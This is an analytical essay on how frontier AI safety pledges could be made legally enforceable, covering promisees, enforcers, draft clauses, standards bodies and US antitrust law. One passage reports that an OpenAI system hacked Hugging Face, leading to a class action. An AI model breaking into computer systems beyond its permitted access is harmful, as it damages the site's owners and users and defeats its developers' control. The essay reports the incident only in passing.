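A government can offer a company contracts or legal protection in exchange for its promise, so it seems a natural promisee. But its priorities change with elections, and a government that loses interest can stop enforcing the promise or even agree to release the company from it. The administration that received the 2023 pledges, for example, left office in January 2025. Members of the public would also find it hard to enforce the promise themselves, for reasons explained below.

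Customers already have contracts with the company and pay it, so a promise in those contracts would easily meet the basic requirements. A hospital group or a bank could insist on a clause that repeats the sample pledge, but ordinary users must accept the company's standard terms, which often exclude promises made elsewhere, such as in a blog post. A customer can also give up the clause in return for a discount.

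Investors could likewise write the promise into their share purchase agreements. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over misleading statements, but only if they lost money by being misled, and breaking a safety pledge might raise the share price. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share offering, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. Such a warning helps to protect the company from its shareholders but doesn't add to its duties toward anyone else.

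An outside evaluator would know almost at once if a company released a model whose safeguards the evaluator had not confirmed. It also needs a contract with the company to do the testing. But the company usually pays the evaluator and may hire it again, so an evaluator that might have to sue has a reason to confirm the safeguards to avoid the dispute. It is better for the evaluator to report what it finds and leave lawsuits to others.

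The remaining option is a permanent body set up to receive pledges, as IEEE and ETSI received patent commitments. The newest joint pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, moves a little way in this direction. It was negotiated over two months after King Charles invited AI developers to a meeting in Scotland. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit working on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles, and signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies are therefore willing to negotiate a text with a private organisation. But a body that drafts a promise is not necessarily its promisee, so whoever writes a pledge should have the body sign as the other party.

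### Why the public can rarely enforce a promise made to a government

American courts have long been reluctant to let individuals sue on contracts that a government made for the public's benefit. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to keep its fire hydrants supplied. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the water pressure was too low, and the owner sued the company. New York's highest court rejected the claim, reasoning that if the owner could sue, so could everyone else whose property burned, and that the company had not agreed to insure the whole city against fire for the price of its water.

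Under section 313 of the Restatement, the summary of American contract law that also contains the intended-beneficiary test, a company that promises a government to serve the public is not normally liable to members of the public for the losses that follow from a breach. The exceptions are when the contract's terms provide for such liability, or when the government itself would be liable to the injured person and a direct claim against the company fits the contract and the policy of the law.

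Identifying a class of people in a contract may not be enough to let its members sue. In the 1960s the federal government paid several companies to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. The companies failed to provide the jobs, and residents sued. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), even though the contracts identified who was supposed to get the jobs. The companies had agreed to repay the government if they failed, and the majority saw no sign that they had also agreed to pay the residents. California courts now ask, among other things, whether letting a third party sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. California's approach matters because several frontier AI companies have their headquarters there.

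Another objection arises when the contract repeats a statute. Drug manufacturers had signed standard agreements with the federal government promising not to charge certain clinics more than a ceiling price. Santa Clara County, which ran such clinics, sued the manufacturers for overcharging. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out the claim. The agreements simply restated duties that Congress had created and left to the government to enforce, so the county could not use contract law to bring a lawsuit that the statute did not allow. An AI pledge that mostly copies existing legal duties could fail in the same way, so the drafter should have the company promise something the law does not already require.

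These cases suggest why "humanity" is a poor choice of beneficiary, even though a safety pledge is for everyone's benefit. If a judge let anyone sue, the company would face an unlimited number of claimants and perhaps unlimited damages, and the judge would doubt that it had agreed to that. A pledge that gives half a dozen named organisations a written right to sue avoids this problem. The company has signed a list of who can sue, so the judge doesn't have to infer its intention from the purpose of the document, as Robart did for Microsoft.

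### Choosing the enforcers

The candidates differ in how soon they would find out about a breach and in how much they would want to stop it.

| Possible enforcer | Likely knowledge of a breach | Reason to sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Little until they use the model | Usually weak | Most of them want the new model |
| Rival signatories | Good, because they watch each other's releases | Strong | They may sue to hinder a competitor, or tacitly agree to ignore each other's breaches |
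| Employees | Often the earliest | Mixed | They risk their careers and owe the company confidentiality |
| Named non-profits | Poor unless someone has to inform them | Strong if AI safety is their purpose | They have little money and may have suffered no loss of their own |
| The public | Mostly from the news | Varies | Courts seldom accept such a wide class |

Rivals and non-profits make a good combination for enforcing a pledge. A rival that has delayed its own model to honour the same pledge loses business when a competitor ignores it, and it can afford the lawyers. Non-profits can sue if the companies would all rather leave one another alone. One of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has already worked with a law firm to bring a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball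 reports that the claim rests on a California law against computer break-ins. It did not need a pledge because the break-in had already happened. A pledge would be most useful before anyone is harmed, when a company is about to release a model without its safeguards.

Employees are more useful as sources of information than as plaintiffs, since few would want to put their names on a lawsuit against their employer. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack. Employees with such concerns need a safe way to tell the enforcers what they know.

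### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk has already gone to court to try to make OpenAI keep its founding promises. He helped found it as a non-profit in 2015 and put in $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's deputy, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge.

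Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. His complaint relied on a "founding agreement" that OpenAI would develop AI to benefit humanity and not for private profit. No single signed document had that title. Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's incorporation papers, and OpenAI denied that it existed. He later dropped the case and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers removed some of the claims before trial, including false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty.

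The claims she finally dismissed were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first was roughly that OpenAI had received Musk's donations for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. The second was that the defendants had made gains it would be unfair for them to keep. By then Musk was asking for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and for Altman to be removed from the board.

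On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026).

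Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. OpenAI has won for now, but it remains undecided whether an AI company's founding promises are enforceable at all.

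The case is more informative about who can sue. California normally leaves the supervision of charities to its attorney general, who declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025. Musk could claim that OpenAI had let him down as a donor, but he also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI countersued, alleging that he was trying to slow it down for his own benefit. Rival signatories who sue on a safety pledge are likely to face the same accusation, which is another reason to include non-profits among those entitled to sue.

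In Musk's trial, each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety, but the judge ruled that the risk of AI wiping out humanity was outside the scope of the case. The claimant in a pledge case would do better to argue about one missing confirmation than about the dangers of AI in general. An enforcer also needs to know exactly when a breach occurred, because Musk lost over dates.

### Opening clauses for the sample pledge

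A first draft might read as follows. "The Body" is whichever organisation receives the pledges, and later clauses would define the other capitalised terms.

> 1. This Pledge is a contract between the Company, for itself and every business it controls, and the Body.
> 2. The Body has asked for the promise in clause 3 and, in exchange for it, promises to give the Company access to the Shared Tests while this Pledge is in force.
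> 3. The Company will not release a Covered Model outside the Company until the Evaluator has confirmed in writing that the Required Safeguards are in place.
> 4. The Company and the Body intend this Pledge to be legally binding. Describing it as voluntary or morally binding does not change this.
> 5. The Company and the Body intend clauses 3 and 6 to benefit (a) every other company that has signed a pledge in this form and (b) the organisations named in the Schedule. Each of them may enforce those clauses in its own name, without the Body's consent and without proving that it relied on them. No one else may do so as a beneficiary.
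> 6. The Company will send everyone described in clause 5 the Evaluator's confirmation at least 14 days before it releases a Covered Model. If it releases one in breach of clause 3, it will tell them within two days.

The first clause identifies who makes the promise and who receives it. It covers the businesses the Company controls because otherwise the Company could release a model through a subsidiary that had not signed.

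Clause 2 supplies the consideration. In the Seattle case, a promise to consider Motorola's technology was enough, but offering something of obvious value is safer. The Body must also offer something new, because in American and English law a benefit the Company has already received does not normally count as consideration for a later promise.

Clause 3 provides that the Company "will not" release the model. The drafter should avoid "intends not to", "aims not to" and "it is our policy not to", because they describe a state of mind.

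Clause 4 would be unnecessary in most business contracts. It is useful here because politicians and company spokespeople will keep calling AI pledges voluntary, and a defendant could otherwise cite this as evidence that nobody meant the pledge to be binding.

Clause 5 departs furthest from the patent forms, which did not state that an implementer could sue. Microsoft won without such a statement, but it wanted a licence for itself, whereas a non-profit enforcing a safety pledge wants protection for other people. The clause therefore states that an enforcer can sue. It also prevents anyone else from suing, a limit the Company will probably insist on. Under the words about reliance, an enforcer does not have to show what it did because of the pledge.

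Clause 6 gives the enforcers two weeks to object, counted from a known date. It may also help the non-profits sue in federal court, where claimants must have suffered a concrete injury. Judges disagree about whether a broken contract is enough by itself, but a non-profit that was entitled to a document and never received it has a better argument that it was injured than one that is only worried. State courts apply their own rules, some of which are more generous.

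### Why a company would sign

One objection to making AI pledges enforceable is that companies sign them precisely because nobody can enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which President Macron launched in November 2026, and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. The French safety group CeSIA responded that the document lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). ETSI's experience also supports this objection, since its members threatened to leave over the strict policy of 1993 and accepted the softer one.

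A company that intends to keep its pledge still has some reason to refuse to make it legally enforceable. It could be sued over an honest disagreement with its evaluator, and even a weak case might cause an expensive delay of weeks to a release. Several industry leaders said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump among the obstacles. The article also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for possibly record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI had put its own off for the year.

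Competition is the easiest of these to deal with in the text of the pledge. AI Lab Watch suggests conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. Each company commits to act if it gets assurance that all the other frontier companies will too, and explains what would count as assurance. The sample pledge could say that it takes effect only when every company on a list has signed, but one refusal would then block the whole scheme. If four of six companies are willing to go ahead without the other two, the drafter could require only four signatures.

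Companies also need to gain something by signing. Contreras sorts patent pledges by motive, and two of his categories fit AI pledges well: restraint that answers the concerns of public authorities, and philanthropy that brings good publicity. The trouble with publicity is that most of it comes on the day of signing, whether or not the company later keeps its word. An inducement works better if someone can withhold it from companies that refuse to sign and take it away from those that break the pledge. Inclusion in a standard met the first condition for patent holders. Four possibilities for AI are:

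- *Procurement.* Governments and large companies could buy models only from signatories. This needs no new institution, and a single large buyer can begin. But a buyer that badly wants the best model will be tempted to make an exception.
- *Insurance.* An insurer could charge signatories less, or refuse to cover a release that breaks the pledge. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that companies do worry about unpredictable claims. Insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a price, however, and a very large company may simply bear the risk itself.
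- *Shared testing.* The body could maintain a common set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so that each company pays for only part of the work. This is the return that clause 2 offers. The largest companies need it least, because they can build their own tests.
- *Liability protection.* A legislature could give signatories that keep the pledge a defence, or a presumption that they took reasonable care, when someone sues over harm caused by a model. This is probably the most valuable offer to a company. It is also the most dangerous to the public, because if the safeguards turn out to be inadequate, the victims may get nothing.

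Shared testing and procurement look like the best incentives to offer first, since neither requires new legislation. Congress is deadlocked over AI and Trump opposes a federal law, so federal liability protection is unlikely soon. Modest benefits may be enough to persuade the first companies to sign if the promise is narrow, few parties can enforce it, and the other leading companies sign on the same terms.

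## Choosing a body to hold the pledges, within competition law

The draft clauses do not define "the Body". Courts require little of it, but standards bodies do more than receive signed forms, and some of their other work would be useful for AI pledges.

### What a body adds to a signed pledge

Membership rules determine who can sign and on what terms. An AI body should accept promises from non-members, as ETSI does, so that any developer can sign the standard pledge without paying for membership or sitting on committees.

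The body also keeps a record of which version of the pledge each company signed, on what date and for which subsidiaries. An enforcer needs these details, and the company's own website is a poor source for them because the company can edit it.

Tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date within months, and a body can replace them without renegotiating every contract. But members could use the same procedure to weaken the promise, as ETSI's members did in 1994. A sensible rule would let technical staff update the tests at short notice but require independent directors to consent to any change to the promise itself.

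Finally, an AI body could exclude a company from its shared tests and from a list that buyers consult. If this hurts the company's business, the body faces a legal risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply retailer as automatically illegal, but it would have been more suspicious if the cooperative had controlled something that retailers needed to compete. An AI body should therefore give written reasons for an exclusion and allow an appeal.

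### The candidates

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, already has most of the right members. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that every major frontier company except xAI belongs to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that those three companies now use the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Rivals will apparently cooperate through the Forum when they all gain. But membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal power to stop a release. If it held the pledges, the companies that made them would also have a large say in whether to enforce them.

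AI executives suggested a different body at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. The companies mainly wanted to avoid different rules in every country. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends changing the proposal so that governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory.

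Brookings takes its models from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed capital rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and national regulators enforce them. Both depend on governments being willing to act, so an AI version would be only as strong as the national laws behind it. Brookings' examples also mostly concern market conduct, such as fair access to computing power, so someone would still have to write the rules on dangerous capabilities.

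Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, has the most detailed plan. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes rules, subject to the SEC's approval, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar members. A penalized member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

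For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join a similar body. The size test could use computing power, revenue or research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that body. Each member company would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to private organisations.

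Thomas gives an example close to the sample pledge. A model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk, so its developer must submit the results of further tests before deployment. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose fines that have the force of federal law.

| Body | Who writes the rules | Who must join | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum today | Member companies | Nobody | Nobody, beyond ending a company's membership |
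| G7 standards body, as the executives proposed it | Companies, in cooperation with governments | Nobody | Not specified |
| G7 standards body, as Brookings would change it | Companies, governments and civil society | Not specified, but compliance would be compulsory | Probably national regulators |
| Supervised body, as Thomas proposes | The body, subject to a government agency's approval | Every company above a size set by law | The body, and perhaps the agency too |

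### How much control the companies should have

The main argument for industry control is that companies know things outsiders don't. Details of training and testing are either secret or in the heads of a few employees, and governments struggle to match those employees' salaries. An industry-run body can also move quickly. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would let an AI body update its tests the same way.

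The case against using a standards body is that companies have misused one to harm a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s, an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He helped arrange an official letter implying that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and his firm's salesmen used it to discourage the newcomer's customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though it had not known of the scheme.

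Government supervision does not always prevent such abuses. Thomas mentions the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, exposed when researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The practice kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards.

Thomas expects less trouble of this kind in AI. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out, and an agency can watch a dozen companies more closely than FINRA can watch its 3,000. The cost argument is convincing, but incumbents can also write rules around methods that only they use. A dozen companies will find it easy to trade favours if each has a board seat. The companies should help write the tests, since nobody else knows enough, but they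 should not control the register, decide whether a member has broken its pledge, or release it from that pledge.

Since Thomas's plan needs an Act of Congress, the practical choice for now is a new non-profit with a majority of independent directors. It could use the Forum's technical work, and an agency could recognise the non-profit later if Congress acts.

### What happens when companies can choose whether to commit

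Until then, careless companies can refuse to sign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab can risk slowing down alone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to study whether a voluntary agreement with sanctions could help.

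In the model, two developers race for a large prize, *B*, over an average of *W* rounds. A developer that works safely pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The faster developer takes the whole prize, and they share it if their speeds are equal. However, an unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*, the risk of a disaster.

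If the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, two safe developers each earn about *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and each earn about (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*, so both developers do better by being safe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a safe developer competing with an unsafe one gets almost nothing, so safety is the better choice against an unknown opponent only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When *p* is between these thresholds, developers cut corners even though they would all do better if nobody did.

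Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to work safely. The agreement binds only if both accept it. A developer that accepts and then cheats loses speed, while one that openly refuses goes unpunished. In a simulated population of 100 developers, in which each tends to copy strategies that earn more, the results depended on the risk:

- *Low risk.* Most developers refused to commit and worked unsafely, which in this model gives the highest total payoff. A rule that punished all unsafe work could make them too cautious.
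- *Intermediate risk.* The commonest strategy was to commit, work safely with anyone else who committed, and punish cheats. Unsafe work became rarer than under punishment alone, especially when punishment was not very efficient.
- *High risk.* Developers worked safely even without an agreement.

The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution punished cheats. Weaker institutional sanctions reduced the benefit at intermediate risk. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers committed and cheated anyway.

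The results support binding pledges with effective sanctions, but developers using the successful strategy worked unsafely whenever the other developer refused to commit. A pledge that takes effect when four of six companies have signed would bind those four even while the other two race ahead, and the model does not show that the four would do well under those conditions.

The model's assumptions also favour voluntary agreements. A careless developer that causes a disaster loses its winnings, but nobody else is harmed. If the model counted harm to the public, safety would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, and an honest refusal to commit would be much harder to defend. The model also assumes that developers notice cheating and can punish it during the race, and it leaves out the possibility that the agreement is illegal.

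### What American competition law allows

Competition authorities have generally welcomed FRAND commitments because they limit the power a patent holder gains from a standard. But a safety pledge may keep a product off the market, and rivals who make one together may be accused of collusion.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

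A good motive may not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that the risks they create are far greater and fall on people who bought nothing from them. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on it because a successful claimant can recover triple damages.

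The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of that work in time is liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. The protection covers writing and revising a standard and using it to assess products. To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by consensus. A body made up only of AI companies would probably not qualify, because it would lack a balance of interests.

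The Act leaves out much of what an AI pledge needs:

- It protects the body, not the companies that take part in it.
- It does not cover agreements that divide markets or restrain prices, or exchanges of information about matters such as sales and marketing that the standard doesn't reasonably require.
- It covers work on *voluntary* standards. A promise not to sell anything that fails the standard goes further, and a court might well treat it as a separate agreement.

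An older part of the same legislation gives similar protection to companies in a joint research venture. That protection could cover shared tests, but it generally does not let the partners agree on how to market their own products.

### Calls for a slowdown, and the lawsuit that followed

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

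Five state legislators went further on 3 September, calling on all frontier companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties could verify compliance. Six days later, OpenAI offered to work with other companies on shared standards, "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

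The legislators' request gives the companies no antitrust immunity. A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only by adopting a clear policy and actively supervising what they do, and a joint statement does neither. Encouragement from federal officials isn't enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it. President Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment is therefore unlikely to protect the companies that signed it.

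On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

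On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

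*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and it contains no leaked emails. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and cites his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

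The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. They will have difficulty proving that general expressions of support amounted to an agreement. The case appears to be at an early stage, and by early December 2026 the press had reported no ruling on whether it could go ahead. Even if the case is weak, it is a warning to drafters that anything a company says in public about coordinating with rivals can end up in a complaint.

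An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

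New guidance on cooperation between competitors would fill a gap. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticizes the Biden administration for withdrawing guidelines from 2000 that included "safety zones" for such cooperation. But the general safety zone covered only companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, so it would have been little use to the leading AI companies. A better option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. IEEE obtained one before changing its patent policy in 2015. Such a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

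### Separate pledges, a common standard and an agreed slowdown

*Separate pledges* carry the least legal risk. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that decides on its own to delay a model has not agreed to anything with its rivals. But identical pledges can be evidence of an agreement if each company signs only because the others will. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named them all. The Supreme Court allowed an inference that the distributors had agreed with one another, because each knew that the plan required the others to take part. A pledge that takes effect only when four companies have signed invites the same inference, so its drafter should assume that a court will find an agreement and make sure that the agreement is defensible.

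*A common safety standard* carries a moderate risk under competition law. The companies agree on tests and safeguards, but each still decides what to build and when to release it. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that the institute did not break the law by delaying certification of a new kind of oil-well rod, partly because customers could still buy it uncertified. The sample pledge is riskier because signatories promise not to release a model without confirmation. It helps that any company that installs the safeguards can release its model at once, whatever its rivals do.

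*An agreed slowdown* carries the most risk. It might set common release dates, cap the computing power used in training, or require everyone to stop when one company's model fails a test. Felstead considers a version in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failure would still keep another's product off the market. The features that make a slowdown work, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also be evidence of an agreement. Most of the problem would disappear if Congress required the companies to stop at certain thresholds, because they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

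The sample pledge should therefore stay as close as possible to a safety standard. A company's right to release a model should depend only on that model and its safeguards. The pledge should also define the safeguards as a minimum. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. AI companies could face a similar accusation if a common standard discouraged any of them from doing more.

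One of the draft clauses also needs to change. Clause 6 requires a company to send the evaluator's confirmation to every other signatory 14 days before a release, which would tell its competitors when the new model was coming. A safer version would be:

> 6. The Company will send the Evaluator's confirmation to the Body and the organisations named in the Schedule at least 14 days before it releases a Covered Model. The recipients will keep the confirmation and the planned release date secret from other signatories until the release. If the Company releases a Covered Model in breach of clause 3, it will tell everyone described in clause 5 within two days.

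The non-profits would still have two weeks to object. Rival signatories could sue over a breach once it was public, but they would no longer learn each other's plans through the pledge.

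## Writing terms precise enough to be breached

The draft pledge does not yet define two terms it depends on, "Covered Model" and "Required Safeguards". Companies will sign more readily if the definitions stay loose. Standards bodies left the word "reasonable" undefined in patent commitments for decades for the same reason, until one of them, IEEE, tried to define it.

### Why "reasonable" stayed undefined

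Some members of a standards body mostly collect royalties and others mostly pay them, so any formula for a "reasonable" price moves money from one group to the other. ETSI's members had threatened to leave over a policy that required them to state a maximum royalty. If "reasonable" is left undefined, both groups can sign, each expecting its own interpretation to prevail.

Competition law was another reason to leave "reasonable" undefined. Buyers who jointly set a maximum price can break the law, just as sellers who fix prices can. When IEEE proposed a definition, some commenters warned of "buyer-side price-fixing", according to Essential Patent Blog's *U.S. Dept. of Justice issues business review letter giving green light* (2015). The risk may be greater in Europe, where recent cases had treated coordination between companies very strictly, as Petit notes in *The IEEE-SA Revised Patent Policy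 and Its Definition of ‘Reasonable’ Rates*.

A company that promises a licence while engineers are still writing a standard also can't tell whether the technology will end up in phones, cars or refrigerators, or how many other patents those products will need. A price that looks fair at signing could therefore be unreasonable ten years later.

Two court cases show how much disagreement vague terms allowed. Motorola first asked Microsoft for $6 to $8 per Xbox for its Wi-Fi patents, and a judge later set the rate at about 3.5 cents. In another Wi-Fi case, the patent owner proposed $16.17 per tablet and the court awarded less than 10 cents. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) cited both cases in a letter to IEEE to show how far apart the two sides could be.

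### What happened when IEEE defined it

IEEE first tried letting patent holders choose whether to state precise terms. From 2007, a patent holder that promised to license could also state its most restrictive terms, including a maximum rate. Only two of the roughly 40 letters of assurance that followed included such terms.

In 2013 IEEE set up a committee to write something firmer. It published four drafts and received 680 comments. The patent committee approved the final text by three votes to two, the standards board by 14 to 5 and the board of governors by 9 to 3. The policy took effect in 2015, with these main terms:

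- *Price.* A reasonable rate is "appropriate compensation" for using the patent, excluding any value that comes from its inclusion in the standard, in the wording that Mondaq reproduces. In the earlier example, Northway could charge for its 10-cent improvement but not for Calder's being locked in.
- *What to measure.* One factor in setting the rate is what the invention adds to the smallest saleable product that uses it, such as a Wi-Fi chip. A royalty of 1% comes to 5 cents on a $5 chip and $5 on a $500 phone.
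- *Comparisons.* Parties should not rely on earlier licences that a patent holder obtained by threatening an injunction.
- *Injunctions.* A patent holder could not seek one unless the implementer refused to comply with the outcome of litigation, including a first appeal.

The second term was especially controversial. It would reverse widespread industry practice and almost certainly reduce patent holders' returns, according to Crowell & Moring's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Revised IEEE Standards Patent Policy*.

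Some patent holders responded by withholding their promises. IEEE does not require a letter of assurance, but it considers the lack of one when deciding whether to approve a standard. *IEEE Patent Policy Changes Seek To Put Brakes On Surging Litigation* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016) reports that Dina Kallay, a critic of the policy who worked for the patent owner Ericsson, said many companies were declining to give the letters, but the article gives no figures.

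The Justice Department's position changed with the administration. In February 2015 it told IEEE that it had no present intention of challenging the policy, and that the ambiguity of "reasonable" could limit the benefits of FRAND promises. In September 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) took what it called "the extraordinary step" of supplementing that letter. It wrote that people had wrongly cited the 2015 letter as an endorsement, and that the policy "may be discouraging participation" in IEEE's work. It also thought that worries about hold-up had largely dissipated. In April 2021, under President Biden, the department reclassified the 2020 letter as advocacy, which seemed to restore the 2015 letter.

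IEEE loosened the policy from January 2023. The new text, set out in Comparative Patent Remedies (2022), kept the basic definition of a reasonable rate but made some of the factors optional. Patent holders no longer had to wait for a first appeal before seeking an injunction, though they still could not seek one against a willing licensee. IEEE also dropped the ban on using licences signed under threat of an injunction as comparisons, a change that IPWatchdog (2022) welcomed as "a new day". The governors approved the looser text without objection, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Announces Decision on Its Standards-related Patent Policy* (2022). They had split 9 to 3 over the earlier, strict text.

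Critics point to the missing letters as evidence that precision drove companies away. Defenders reply in an article published by Competition Policy International (2023) that the 2015 policy was responsible for successful standards development and that the revision added needless uncertainty. Both may be right about what they observed, because a company can keep sending engineers to meetings while refusing to promise anything about its patents. Settling the question would require comparing letters and technical contributions before and after 2015, at IEEE and at bodies that kept the old wording. It seems likely that IEEE lost some promises because of the policy, but it is much less clear whether it lost any technology.

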